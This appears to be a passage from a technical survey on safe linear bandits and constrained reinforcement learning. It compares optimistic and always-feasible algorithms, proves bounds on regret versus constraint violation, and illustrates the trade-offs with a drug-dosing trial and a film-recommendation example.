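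Their algorithm, DOSLB (doubly-optimistic safe linear bandit), keeps a confidence region for the reward vector and one for each unknown constraint. In each round, it plays the action in the optimistic set that has the highest reward allowed by the reward vector's confidence region. A revised version appeared as *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024).

Write r_t for twice the confidence width at the action DOSLB plays. With high probability, two things hold in every round:

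- The action exceeds each true limit by at most r_t, as before.
- Its reward falls short of the best feasible reward by at most r_t. The best feasible action x* was available in the optimistic set, so x_t must have looked at least as good as x* really is, and appearances can be wrong by at most r_t.

So DOSLB can play a very unsafe or very ineffective action only if r_t is large, which means it has rarely tried anything in that direction. The resulting measurement shrinks the width there a lot, so the algorithm can't keep making large mistakes. The sum of r_t is about d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so regret and total violation are both at most of that order on every problem.

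### Which constraints bind

Chen and colleagues need a finer argument to get regret of order log²T. The best action in a linear programme lies at a corner of the feasible set, where d constraints *bind* (hold with equality). If the learner knows all the constraints, an optimistic algorithm plays only true corners. Since there are finitely many corners, every suboptimal one is worse than the best by at least some gap Δ. The algorithm can play a suboptimal corner only while r_t is at least Δ, which leads to the log²T/Δ rate.

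This argument fails when the constraints are unknown, because the corners move with every new estimate. DOSLB can play points arbitrarily close to the best action without ever playing the best action itself, so no fixed gap separates the best action from the next best.

Chen and colleagues track which constraints bind at the played action instead of the action's location. Every action DOSLB plays is a corner of the feasible region under some plausible version of the constraints, so some set of d constraints binds there. There are finitely many such sets, and a wrong set can bind only while r_t is large.

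Their example has two dimensions. The learner maximises x₁ + 2x₂ subject to one unknown constraint, x₂ ≤ ½, and three known ones: x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. The best action is (1, ½), with a reward of 2. Two constraints bind at each corner, which gives six possible pairs:

| Binding pair | Where the two meet | Reward there | Smallest r_t at which DOSLB can play the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
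| Unknown limit, x₁ ≤ 1 | (1, ½) | 2 (the best action) | any |
| Unknown limit, x₁ ≥ x₂ | (½, ½) | 1.5 | 1/8 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 | (1, 1) | 3, but infeasible by ½ | 1/2 |
| x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≥ 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≥ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown limit, x₂ ≥ 0 | nowhere (parallel) | none | 1 |

The point (1, 1) shows how the constraint excludes a wrong pair. This point exceeds the limit by ½, and DOSLB never exceeds the limit by more than r_t, so DOSLB can't play it once r_t is below ½.

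The value of 1/8 comes from comparing two bounds on the reward. When the unknown limit and x₁ ≥ x₂ both bind, uncertainty about the limit lets the played point move along the line x₁ = x₂ by up to r_t in each coordinate. Moving one unit in both coordinates adds 3 to the reward, so the reward is at most 1.5 + 3r_t. DOSLB's reward is also always at least 2 − r_t, and both bounds can hold only if r_t ≥ 1/8.

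The smallest value in the last column is the gap of the whole problem, which Chen and colleagues write as Ξ. Here Ξ = 1/8, although the best feasible corner beats the next best by 1/2. Uncertainty about the limit can make a wrong corner look better than it is, so the learner needs a more precise estimate to rule it out.

### From the gap to the rates

The finer bounds follow from C, the sum of r_t² over the run. C is of order d²log²T by the elliptic potential lemma.

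- **Wrong pairs or sets.** DOSLB plays a wrong set only when r_t ≥ Ξ, so it does so in at most C/Ξ² rounds.
- **Regret.** In those rounds r_t is at most r_t²/Ξ, so together they contribute at most C/Ξ, or about d²log²T/Ξ.
- **Violation beyond a tolerance ε.** The excess can pass ε only if r_t is above ε, so by the same step the sum of the excesses beyond ε is at most C/ε.

The regret bound also requires that rounds with the right set of binding constraints add no regret. Chen and colleagues prove that, after the first d rounds, an action at which only those constraints bind earns at least as much as x*. This happens because DOSLB picks the plausible constraints that leave the most room for reward, which tends to push the corner outwards, past the true limit.

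Chen and colleagues' bound on the violation beyond ε has the smaller of Ξ and ε in its denominator, although the step above needs only ε there. The bound holds for all ε simultaneously, and DOSLB doesn't take ε or Ξ as input, so a doctor can choose the tolerance ε after the trial.

The log²T regret bound needs conditions that the general √T bounds don't. The best action must be unique, and every set of d constraints that binds there must determine a single point. The measurement noise must also vary in every direction, which the learner can ensure by adding a tiny bit of its own noise. Chen and colleagues consider these conditions weak, but leave open whether the one on binding constraints is necessary.

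### Slightly over the limit, almost every time

DOSLB achieves regret of order log²T by identifying which constraints bind, without locating the best action precisely. The exact position of the limit remains uncertain by about 1/√t. Because DOSLB favours reward within that uncertainty, it tends to choose actions just outside the limit.

The dosing example is an extreme case. For the first patient, the binding constraint is the known maximum of 10 mg. For everyone else it is the side-effect limit, which is correct. DOSLB therefore plays the wrong set for only one of the million patients and has no regret, but it gives all of them more than 6 mg.

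The bound on excess beyond ε also means that DOSLB's √T violation can't consist of √T large excesses in long runs. In the dosing example, roughly the first 900 patients are more than 0.1 points over the limit, and their excess beyond 0.1 adds up to about 90 points however long the trial runs. With a tolerance of 0.01, the figures are 90,000 patients and 900 points. Chen and colleagues argue that small excesses are tolerable for many real limits, but the bound is less reassuring for the first few patients, who are the furthest over.

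The √T violation arises because the learner has to locate a limit on a continuous scale. With a finite list of actions, a modified DOSLB has regret and total violation both of order log²T. Suppose the drug comes only in tablets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 mg. After one patient on 10 mg, the plausible slopes start at 1.7, so 8 mg would score at least 13.6, which is above the limit. The doctor gives 6 mg to everyone else, and the total violation stays at 8 points. An always-feasible doctor does much worse, because the mean score at 6 mg is exactly at the limit. No amount of data can certify that tablet, so every patient gets 4 mg or less.

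Total violation can also be of order log²T on a continuous scale if the unknown coefficients can take only certain values, because the learner can then identify the constraint exactly from a finite amount of data. Chen and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a coefficient may record whether a drug binds to a receptor. Without this restriction on the coefficients, no algorithm on a continuous scale can keep both regret and total violation below order √T on every problem, so DOSLB's log²T regret must come with violation of order √T on some problems.

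### The comparison with Safe-LTS

Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS on the two-dimensional problem in the table, over 10,000 rounds and 30 runs. Safe-LTS is the always-feasible Thompson sampling algorithm that Moradipari, Amani and colleagues introduced in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (2019). Its safe starting action was (0, 0), with a starting margin of ½.

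Safe-LTS never violated the constraint, but its average regret was above 7,000. The best action earns 20,000 over the run, so Safe-LTS lost more than a third of the available reward. Its signed constraint values added up to about −3,000, which means it stayed about 0.3 below the limit of 0.5 on average.

DOSLB's signed regret was negative because it earned more than the best feasible action. When only shortfalls are counted, its regret was close to zero in most runs and reached about 100 in a few. Its total violation was about 800, or 0.08 per round, which is 16% of the limit. The cumulative violation beyond a tolerance of 0.05 almost stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds.

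DOSLB also did far better than its theoretical bound. In most runs it played a wrong pair in fewer than 100 rounds, while the bound, ignoring constants, is about 21,700, which is more than the total number of rounds.

Staying feasible probably doesn't account for most of the 7,000. In this problem, exceeding the limit by one unit adds about two units of reward, so a violation of 800 adds roughly 1,600. In the dosing example, the pessimistic doctor lost about as much as the optimistic one gained. If that symmetry held here, an always-feasible algorithm with similar widths would have a regret of around 1,600. This rough calculation suggests that much of the difference comes from Safe-LTS itself.

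Safe-LTS is also an older baseline. Moradipari and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T with an extra factor of log^(3/2)T, which is about 28 at 10,000 rounds. The test left out later always-feasible algorithms such as ROFUL, from Hutchinson and colleagues, and OSOCO. It also covers only one small problem, so it is better evidence that DOSLB works than that staying feasible adds a lot of regret.

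### Faster algorithms

DOSLB's main practical weakness is computation. Finding its action is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For the experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the elliptical confidence regions with slightly larger ones that have flat sides. The algorithm then has to solve

(2d)^(U+1)

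convex programmes in every round, and its regret bound grows by a factor of up to √d. With two dimensions and one unknown constraint, that is 16 programmes. With ten drugs and five unknown limits, it is 64 million.

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) replaces the search with random draws. Its method, COLTS, adds random noise to the current estimates of the reward and the constraints, in proportion to their uncertainty, and finds the best action for the perturbed problem. When the known constraints are linear, this problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

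The difficulty is that the argument works only if the perturbed reward makes x* look at least as good as it is and, at the same time, every perturbed constraint still allows x*. With standard normal noise, each of these events has a probability of at least about 16%. If the draws are independent and there are five constraints, the probability that all six events occur may be as low as 0.16⁶, or about 1 in 60,000.

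Gangrade and Saligrama avoid this by using the same random vector for the reward and all the constraints. They scale it by the uncertainty, then add it to the reward estimate and subtract it from each constraint estimate. A draw that makes x* look better then also makes it look safer under every constraint, so the chance of success stays at about 16% however many constraints there are.

They turn this into two algorithms that permit violation:

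- **R-COLTS** makes several draws in each round, solves the perturbed problem for each, and plays the solution with the highest perturbed reward. Because each draw succeeds with a chance of about 16%, 80 draws all fail only about once in a million rounds. The number of draws needed grows like log T.
- **E-COLTS** makes one draw per round and adds a small amount of uniform exploration. It needs some action to satisfy the constraints with slack, though the learner doesn't have to know which.

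R-COLTS has regret and total violation of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, and requires only that a feasible action exists. This is DOSLB's general guarantee with an extra factor of √d, but R-COLTS is the first algorithm of this type that runs in polynomial time. The guarantee is weaker than log²T regret on problems with a large gap Ξ. E-COLTS has the same order of violation, but its regret bound grows when every action with slack has a poor reward relative to that slack. The bound also has a term proportional to d divided by the fourth power of the slack, which is 10,000d when the slack is 0.1.

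### Other settings

The choice between log²T regret and log²T violation appears more directly in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, by Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025). In one of their examples, a film platform recommends titles to users and must ensure a minimum average revenue for each content provider. It doesn't know in advance how much revenue each provider's films will bring in from users who want, say, comedy or romance.

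The paper gives two algorithms for this problem. OLP is optimistic about both the total revenue and the constraints, and has polylogarithmic regret with violation of order √T. OPLP is pessimistic about the constraints, and has regret of order √T with polylogarithmic violation. Only OPLP needs the constraints to be satisfiable with some slack. As with DOSLB, the proofs depend on how quickly the learner identifies the binding constraints. The constraints apply to the platform's lottery over recommendations, so violation is measured on the average revenue that the lottery would produce.

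In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situations that the learner faces later. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, study runs of K episodes with H steps each, where every step has its own constraint. Their algorithm, LSVI-AE, estimates both future reward and constraint values optimistically, and plays the action with the highest value of

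optimistic future reward − Z·(optimistic excess over the limit).

The excess counts as zero for any action in the optimistic set. The learner can still take actions outside that set, but the penalty Z is at least k in episode k, so they soon stop being worthwhile. The extra violation from these actions totals at most 2H²log K. The rest of the violation comes from the confidence widths, as in Sridharan and Yoo's argument, and is about H√(dK) for linear constraints. Regret is of order √(d³H⁴K). Each state must have a safe action, but the learner doesn't need to know which action is safe.

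Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They used a 10 × 10 grid and 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. LSVI-AE collected about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored the hazards, with much lower violation. A third algorithm, which adjusted its penalty according to signed constraint values, learned little. The scoring helps to explain this result. A hazard counts as +1 and a safe action as −1, so if the agent hits a hazard at the same step in every second episode, the penalty repeatedly rises by 1 and falls back.

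None of these three algorithms is always feasible, so the experiment can't show how much regret strict feasibility would have added. The theoretical comparison is more useful. Wei and colleagues cite an always-feasible algorithm by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), whose regret is also of order √(d³H⁴K). That algorithm must be given a safe action for every state in advance. Here, permitting violation removes that requirement but doesn't improve the proven regret rate.

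## What do lower bounds prove when the constraint is fixed?

DOSLB keeps its regret near log²T on favourable problems, but its total violation grows like √T. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep both near log²T on every problem, even if the problems look easy. Their proof needs only a one-dimensional action and one unknown number with two possible values.

### Two slopes that look alike

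The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1 and earns x. The constraint is ax ≤ ¼, where the slope a is either (1+κ)/2 or (1−κ)/2 for some small κ. After each round, the learner sees ax plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The largest feasible action is 1/(4a). The best action is therefore 1/(2(1+κ)) for the steep slope and 1/(2(1−κ)) for the shallow one, and the midpoint between them is 1/(2(1−κ²)). Every action is wrong for one of the slopes:

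- If the slope is steep, any action at or above the midpoint exceeds the limit by at least κ/4.
- If the slope is shallow, any action below the midpoint earns at least κ/2 less than the best action.

These values follow the paper's appendix. The main text has two mistakes. It gives the midpoint as 2/1−κ², which lies outside the allowed range, and it gives both losses as 2κ.

For T = 10,000, take κ = 0.01. The slopes are 0.505 and 0.495, the best actions are about 0.4950 and 0.5051, and their midpoint is 0.50005. Each round on the wrong side of the midpoint adds about 0.0025 to the violation or 0.005 to the regret.

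The learner can avoid these losses only by finding out which slope is true. At action x, the mean measurements under the two slopes differ by κx, which is at most κ. The average of n measurements has a standard error of 1/√n, so the learner can begin to detect the difference only after about 1/κ² rounds. With κ = 0.01, that is the whole run of 10,000 rounds.

Chen and colleagues make this precise with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how well the data can separate the two slopes. Each round adds (κx)²/2 to D, so D is at most Tκ²/2 after T rounds. They then use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which states that for any event, the chance that it happens under one slope plus the chance that it doesn't happen under the other is at least ½e^(−D).

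The event here is that the learner plays at or above the midpoint in at least half the rounds. This is a mistake if the slope is steep, while playing below the midpoint in more than half the rounds is a mistake if the slope is shallow. With κ = 1/√T, D is at most ½, so the probabilities of these two mistakes add up to at least 0.30, and at least one of them is 0.15 or more.

A learner that makes the mistake spends half the run on the wrong side, which adds at least Tκ/8 to its regret or violation. For one of the two slopes, the expected regret or the expected violation is therefore at least

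(Tκ/32) · e^(−Tκ²/2).

A smaller κ reduces the regret from each mistake but makes the slopes harder to tell apart. The expression is largest at κ = 1/√T, where it equals √T/(32√e), or about 0.019√T. At T = 10,000 that is about 1.9, so the theorem matters for its √T rate rather than its constant.

### Why an easy problem still has a √T term

In ordinary bandit problems, √T lower bounds come from actions with almost the same reward. Each mistake adds very little regret, but the learner needs most of the run to find the better action. If the constraints are known and the reward gap between corners of the feasible set is large, regret of order log²T is possible.

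The example above has no such near-ties. For a given slope, the corners are 0, 1 and the best action. Choosing 0 loses at least 0.4 in reward, and choosing 1 exceeds the limit by at least 1/8. Chen and colleagues call such a problem 1/8-well-separated. A learner that knew the exact position of each corner could quickly find the best one. But the best corner lies on an unknown limit, and t noisy measurements can locate it only to within about 1/√t.

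The theorem concerns a pair of slopes that move closer together as T grows, and it doesn't rule out doing well on any single slope by guessing it correctly. A learner that plays x = ½ until the data clearly contradict that choice will usually have no regret and no violation if the slope a is exactly ½. But it will also keep playing ½ when the slope is 0.505 or 0.495, because 10,000 rounds are too few to show the error clearly.

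The √T term also requires an unknown constraint that binds at the best action. If only known constraints bind there, the learner doesn't have to locate anything on a continuous scale. This is why Safe-LUCB could reach √T regret when the best action had slack, but its proven rate was only T^(2/3) when it didn't.

### Who pays in regret and who pays in violation

An always-feasible algorithm can't violate the constraint to reduce its regret, so it must incur higher regret. The theorem doesn't quite prove this as stated, because it bounds expected violation, and an always-feasible algorithm may violate the constraint badly in a fraction δ of its runs. A small change to the argument covers this case.

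If the slope is steep, the best action is 0.4950, and an always-feasible algorithm ever plays above it with probability at most δ. By the same inequality, if the slope is shallow, the algorithm stays at or below 0.4950 for the entire run with probability at least 0.30 − δ. In those runs it loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, or 100 in total. With δ = 0.05, its expected shortfall is therefore at least 25, or √T/4.

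For the drug trial with a million patients, the same calculation uses slopes of 2 and about 2.00017 points per mg, for which the best doses are 6 mg and 5.9995 mg. A doctor who always stays feasible but can't tell these slopes apart loses up to 500 mg over the trial, and the expected loss under the lower slope is at least about 120 mg. The pessimistic doctor in the earlier example lost about 3,000 mg, so better algorithms could still reduce the constant considerably, but they can't improve on the √T rate.

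An optimistic algorithm can instead allow some constraint violation. DOSLB does this and keeps its regret near log²T/Ξ, where the gap Ξ determines how quickly it identifies the binding constraints. Chen and colleagues also prove that the factor 1/Ξ is necessary. If, for some fixed a < 1, an algorithm keeps both regret and violation below Tᵃ on every problem, then its regret or its violation must grow at least as fast as log T/Ξ on some problem with gap at least Ξ.

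The advantage in regret disappears when Ξ is small. At Ξ = 1/√T, the bound log²T/Ξ is larger than √T, and the general √T bound takes over. In the worst case, the regret of both kinds of algorithm therefore has the same order. The comparison for a fixed linear constraint, leaving out logarithms in the √T entries and all factors other than T, is:

| Algorithm | Regret, worst case | Regret, well-separated problems | Total violation |
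| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-feasible | √T | √T | 0 |
| Optimistic (DOSLB) | √T | log²T | √T |

The zero holds with probability at least 1−δ, and the log²T entry also needs the conditions described for DOSLB, such as a unique best action.

The linear problem does not force the T^(2/3) regret of Safe-LUCB and SO-PGD, since ROFUL and OSOCO stay feasible with √T regret. The 2020 algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues also achieves √T regret, but its constraint applies only to the average over its randomized choice of action. Given these upper bounds, no lower bound can exceed √T by more than logarithmic factors when the constraint is linear and fixed, the action set is convex, and the learner knows a safe starting action with a fixed margin. This includes linear bandits, where the learner sees only a noisy reward.

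### Where staying feasible costs more than √T

Finite action sets can make the regret of an always-feasible algorithm linear in T. In the tablet example, the always-feasible doctor could never certify the 6 mg tablet and gave 4 mg instead, a loss of 2 million mg over a million patients. By the two-slope argument, no other always-feasible algorithm can avoid this loss. If the slope were 2.000001 instead of 2, the 6 mg tablet would break the constraint, so the doctor could give it with probability at most δ. No trial of realistic length can tell these slopes apart, so the doctor almost never gives the tablet when the slope is 2 either.

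On a continuous scale, the doctor could have given 5.9 mg, then 5.95 mg, and so on. Lotteries over tablets also allow gradual steps, because the doctor can raise the probability of a strong tablet as the estimates improve. With n tablets, the always-feasible algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues has regret of about √(nT)/s, where s is the starting margin. But such a lottery can give half the patients a dose far above the limit, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

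A nonlinear constraint can have the same effect as tablets. Suppose the mean score is 5 at every dose up to 4 mg, and above 4 mg it either stays at 5 or jumps to 20. Scores at 4 mg or less give no evidence about which case is true. An always-feasible doctor can't try 5 mg, because that would break the limit if the score jumps. If higher doses are in fact safe, the doctor never finds out, and regret again grows linearly with the number of rounds. Linear constraints avoid this problem because every score, even at a low dose, is evidence about the same slope.

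### The bound for reinforcement learning

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) proves a lower bound for a setting where learning whether one option is safe doesn't help predict whether another is. A learner takes T = HK steps, in K episodes of H steps each, in an environment with S states. Each state has an unknown cost, which the learner measures with noise on arrival. A state is unsafe if its cost exceeds a limit, and the total violation is the sum of these excesses.

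Their theorem shows that any algorithm whose expected regret is at most HK/24 on every problem has an expected total violation of at least order √(ST) on some problem. Since the reward is at most 1 per step, the regret condition allows the algorithm to lose about 4% of the largest possible reward. Any algorithm with sublinear regret meets this condition in long runs.

The proof uses a tree. In the first third of each episode, the learner moves down the branches to one of n leaves, and it stays in that leaf for the rest of the episode. Leaf 1 is safe but pays nothing. Every other leaf pays 1 per step, and there are two kinds of problem:

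- In the base problem, every leaf except leaf 1 exceeds the limit by a small amount Δ.
- In each alternative problem, one of those paying leaves is exactly at the limit and therefore safe.

In an alternative problem, a learner that stays in leaf 1 has large regret. To avoid this, it has to visit the leaves that give reward and measure their costs, but in the base problem each of those visits is a violation. If Δ is small enough, the learner can't tell which problem it is in, so it keeps visiting unsafe leaves.

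The number of states matters because the learner has to divide its measurements among the leaves. With n leaves, each leaf that gives reward receives about 1/n of the measurements on average, so an excess about √n times larger can go undetected. For example, with 101 leaves and a million steps spent in them, the proof sets the excess Δ to 0.005. With probability at least 0.059, the learner spends at least half the episodes in unsafe leaves, for a total violation of at least 2,500. The expected violation is therefore at least about 150.

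The contrapositive of the theorem is that an algorithm that never violates the constraint must have regret above HK/24 on some problem of this class, so its regret is linear in T. A more direct argument from the tree gives a larger constant. In the base problem, an always-feasible algorithm visits a leaf that gives reward with probability at most δ. An alternative problem produces the same data until the learner visits the leaf that differs. The algorithm therefore stays in leaf 1 with probability at least 1−δ in the alternative problem too, and loses all the reward available in the leaves, which is two thirds of HK.

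### Why this does not contradict zero-violation algorithms

Some reinforcement learning algorithms stay feasible with regret of order √K, and Wei and colleagues list the assumptions behind two of them. The 2021 algorithm by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang needs a known safe action in every state. A 2023 algorithm by Shi, Liang and Shroff needs a known safe subgraph, which is a set of safe states, actions and transitions.

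Both also assume that costs are linear in known features and that the action sets are star-convex. In a star-convex set, the straight line from a central action, here the known safe one, to any other action stays inside the set. The learner can therefore take a small step away from the safe action, measure the cost, and use the result to judge whether a larger step would be safe.

This method can't work on the tree of Xiong and colleagues, because the learner is either in a leaf or not, and measurements in one leaf give no information about another. Their setting also has no known safe actions, but adding one wouldn't be enough. In the direct argument above, regret is linear even if the learner knows from the start that leaf 1 is safe. A zero-violation algorithm needs both a safe start and some structure that lets it extrapolate from safe actions to untested ones.

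For linear costs without a safe start, Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(HK) on violation. This must mean that every algorithm has that much violation on some problem, since an algorithm can have none on a particular problem if it happens to choose only safe actions there. They also prove that regret is at least of order Hd√(HK), so allowing violation doesn't remove the √K term from regret in the worst case. The upper bounds for their optimistic algorithm, LSVI-AE, exceed both lower bounds by a factor of √(dH), ignoring logarithms. With d = 20 features and H = 15 steps per episode, that factor is about 17.

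### The size of the violation depends on the problem

Xiong and colleagues match their √(ST) lower bound with an optimistic algorithm, SUCBVI, which treats each state as safe until measurements show otherwise. It also plans backwards from the states it has classed as unsafe, because a state can be safe in itself and still make later danger unavoidable, as when a self-driving car approaches a bend too fast.

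SUCBVI has total violation of order √(ST) + S²AH², where A is the number of actions. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least C, the first term falls to about S/C, and the violation stops growing with T, apart from logarithmic factors. This is because the number of states is finite, and SUCBVI can avoid the unsafe ones once it has identified them. The lower bound is consistent with this because the excess Δ in the tree shrinks as T grows. When C is about √(S/T), S/C is again about √(ST).

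The remaining term can be very large. It covers episodes in which an action leads to a state that the learner has never seen it lead to before. This can happen up to S²AH times, and each time can affect all H steps of the episode, which gives S²AH². With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, that is 4 million. Violation is at most 1 per step, so the bound guarantees nothing in the first 4 million steps.

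Their other lower bound shows that a constraint can make regret worse even if the algorithm is allowed to violate it. In this construction, a shortcut leads to an unsafe state with a high reward. An unconstrained learner soon discovers that the shortcut is best, but a constrained learner has to compare many safe routes whose rewards are nearly equal, which takes much longer.

For one choice of parameters, regret without the constraint is of order T^(1/4), ignoring logarithms and factors other than T. With the constraint, any algorithm whose violation is at most of order √T has regret of at least order √(HST) on one of the problems. At a million steps, T^(1/4) is about 32 and √T is 1,000. In the one-dimensional example, the learner could choose whether to incur regret or violation, but here even allowing violation of order √T doesn't bring regret below that order, because the difficulty is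 in comparing safe options, not in locating the limit.

### Moving the √T between regret and violation

When the difficulty is locating the limit, a designer can choose how to divide the √T term between regret and violation. In the dosing example, the doctor estimates the highest safe dose after each patient, then moves a fixed number of standard errors below or above it. This number alone sets the split. The table gives approximate expected totals for a million patients, counting shortfalls and excesses separately so they can't offset each other.

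| Dose relative to the estimated limit | Total shortfall (mg) | Total violation (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 standard errors below | 3,000 | 1 |
| 2 below | 2,000 | 17 |
| 1 below | 1,100 | 170 |
| At the estimate | 400 | 800 |
| 1 above | 80 | 2,200 |
| 3 above | 0.4 | 6,000 |

Every entry grows like √T, as the lower bound requires for at least one of the two columns, but the trade-off between benefit and violation varies a lot. Moving from three standard errors below the estimate to two recovers 1,000 mg of benefit and adds about 16 points of violation, while moving from the estimate itself to one standard error above it recovers only 320 mg and adds 1,400 points. Even a margin of three standard errors isn't enough for a strict guarantee over the whole trial, which is why the formula for β gives a multiplier of at least 5.3.

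Adjusting this one parameter works for one drug because every dose gives information about the only unknown slope. With several drugs, a doctor who chooses doses near the estimate may never test a useful drug, as in the example with drugs A and B. An algorithm for that case needs separate settings for how much to explore and how cautious to be about the limit.

A fixed tolerance affects regret more than any of these settings. Chen and colleagues argue that always-feasible methods would still have √T regret if the constraint were slightly relaxed, because they must stay near the safe start for a long time. That is true if the algorithm keeps aiming for the original limit. But suppose the pessimistic doctor may use a limit of 12.1 points, while the benchmark stays at 6 mg. After about 900 patients, the highest dose certain to satisfy the relaxed limit reaches 6 mg, so the total shortfall stops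 at roughly 45 mg, however long the trial continues. However, later patients may all be up to 0.1 points over the original limit, so total violation can grow linearly.

### Trade-offs with many binding constraints

For the film platform, Ben Yahmed and colleagues offer the same choice through two algorithms. OLP keeps regret polylogarithmic, and OPLP does the same for violation. In each round, both solve a linear programme for the share of recommendations that each provider should receive in each genre. They differ only in the revenues they assume when checking the guarantees. OLP uses the highest plausible values and OPLP the lowest. If no allocation meets the guarantees at the lowest values, OPLP temporarily does what OLP does.

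The √T term in OLP's violation bound also contains the square root of the number of providers whose guarantee binds. If no guarantee binds, regret and violation are both of order log²T. This is consistent with the earlier point that only binding unknown constraints create the √T term.

OPLP is cautious, but it has no known safe start, so it can violate the guarantees until its estimates are good enough. Its violation bound is proportional to log²T/ρ², where ρ is the largest margin by which some allocation can exceed all the guarantees at once. Although log²T/ρ² grows more slowly than √T, it is about 19,000 when ρ = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

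Their lower bound shows that neither algorithm can eliminate the √T term. It uses three providers and three genres, but the difficulty lies in setting provider 2's share of the recommendations in one genre. In that genre, provider 1 earns 1 per recommendation and provider 2 earns ½, after weighting by how common the genre is. Provider 2 must earn ¼ on average and earns nothing in the other genres, so the platform should give it exactly half the recommendations in this one. If provider 2's films earn slightly less than ½, it needs slightly more than half.

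The share plays the same role as the dose. If the share is too high, the platform loses revenue, and if it is too low, provider 2 misses its guarantee. After t rounds, the platform can't locate the right share more precisely than about 1/√t. Every algorithm therefore has an expected sum of regret and violation at least of order √T on some problem close to this one.

In a simpler version of the problem, an algorithm can reduce the smaller of the two totals to a constant. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Baudry and colleagues, in which there are no genres and every provider has a revenue guarantee. An algorithm can then have constant regret with √T violation, or constant violation with √T regret. The platform must recommend every provider regularly to meet the guarantees, so it keeps collecting data on all of them without separate exploration.

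With more than two providers and more than one genre, the best allocation no longer provides all of this information, because it always leaves at least one provider out of some genre. The platform still has to test that provider in that genre occasionally, in case it earns more than expected. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that in their example, any consistent policy, roughly one that performs well on every problem in the long run, has regret of at least order log T. OLP's log²T regret is therefore within a factor of log T of the best possible rate in this example.

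## What does a known safe start buy, and what can a constant amount of violation replace?

The always-feasible algorithms with √T regret all start from an action that satisfies the constraint with some slack. Without slack, a safe action can be useless. Sridharan and Yoo show this with the constraint f·a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1 and the only action the learner knows to be safe is a = 0.

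Any action other than 0 might be infeasible, because f could point in the same direction, so the pessimistic set contains only 0. Playing 0 returns only noise, because f·0 is zero whatever f is. The learner therefore gets no information about f, the pessimistic set never grows, and regret can rise linearly with T.

A version of the dosing example has the same problem. Suppose every patient already takes a treatment with a mean score of exactly 12, and the doctor can add up to 1 mg of drug C. Each milligram of C gives 1 unit of benefit and changes the score by an unknown amount between −1 and +1 point. A doctor who must always stay feasible can never give any C. If C lowers the score by half a point per mg, each patient misses 1 unit of benefit, or a million units over a million patients. If the existing treatment scored 11.5 instead, the doctor could safely give the first patient half a milligram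 and learn about C from every score.

An optimistic doctor avoids this difficulty by giving 1 mg until the data rule out that C is harmless. If C lowers the score, there is no regret and no violation. If C raises it by half a point per mg, then with λ = 1 and β = 3 as before, about 36 patients receive the drug and the total violation is about 18 points. For a smaller slope f, the total is about 9/f, because the doctor takes longer to detect the harm. Over a million patients, the worst case is a slope of about 0.003, which gives a total of 3,000 points, or 3√T. This matches the √T rate that Sridharan and Yoo prove for the optimistic learner.

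### Safe sets that cannot grow

Sridharan and Yoo turn the example into a general theorem about sets of actions, here called P*, with three properties:

- Every action in P* satisfies the true constraint.
- For each action outside P*, some candidate constraint makes it infeasible and still agrees with the true constraint everywhere in P*.
- Every action in P* has a loss at least c higher than the best feasible action.

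An algorithm that plays only actions it can certify never leaves P*, even if it measures every constraint value in P* perfectly, and its regret is at least cT. For drug C, P* contains only the zero dose. For the drug whose score might jump above 4 mg, P* contains all doses up to 4 mg.

The harder part of the theorem is showing when such a set must exist. The mapping in the always-feasible method produces a safe action but adds loss. The relevant quantity is this added loss minus κ times the uncertainty at the safe action, averaged over the run. If this average stays above zero in the limit for some κ > 0, whatever mapping the learner uses, then a set like P* exists and no always-feasible algorithm can have sublinear regret.

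This is because the average uncertainty at the played actions goes to zero when the constraint class has finite eluder dimension. Any remaining loss means that the safe actions aren't good enough, even though the learner knows them almost perfectly.

The theorem is asymptotic, so it shows what is possible and what is not, but it doesn't give a rate. It also covers a narrow case, in which the loss function is fixed and every infeasible action has the same loss as the best feasible one. That is enough to prove that some condition on the safe start is necessary, but not to show how regret depends on the size of the margin.

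### Mixing in a safe baseline

A baseline with slack lets the learner try something uncertain. The arithmetic is simplest in the setting of Pacchiano and colleagues, where the constraint applies only to a lottery's average cost. Suppose the baseline is under the limit by s, and a candidate is over it by at most e, according to a pessimistic estimate. The learner plays the baseline with probability λ and the candidate otherwise. The average stays within the limit if

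λs ≥ (1 − λ)e,

so the smallest safe share for the baseline is λ = e/(s + e). When e is much smaller than s, this is about e/s.

| Estimated excess e | Baseline's share, s = 1 | Baseline's share, s = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 67% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% |

This is the same calculation as shrinking an action towards the origin, applied to probabilities instead of doses. It also works for tablets and policies, which the learner can't scale down. But as in the earlier coin-flip example, individual patients can still receive an unsafe dose.

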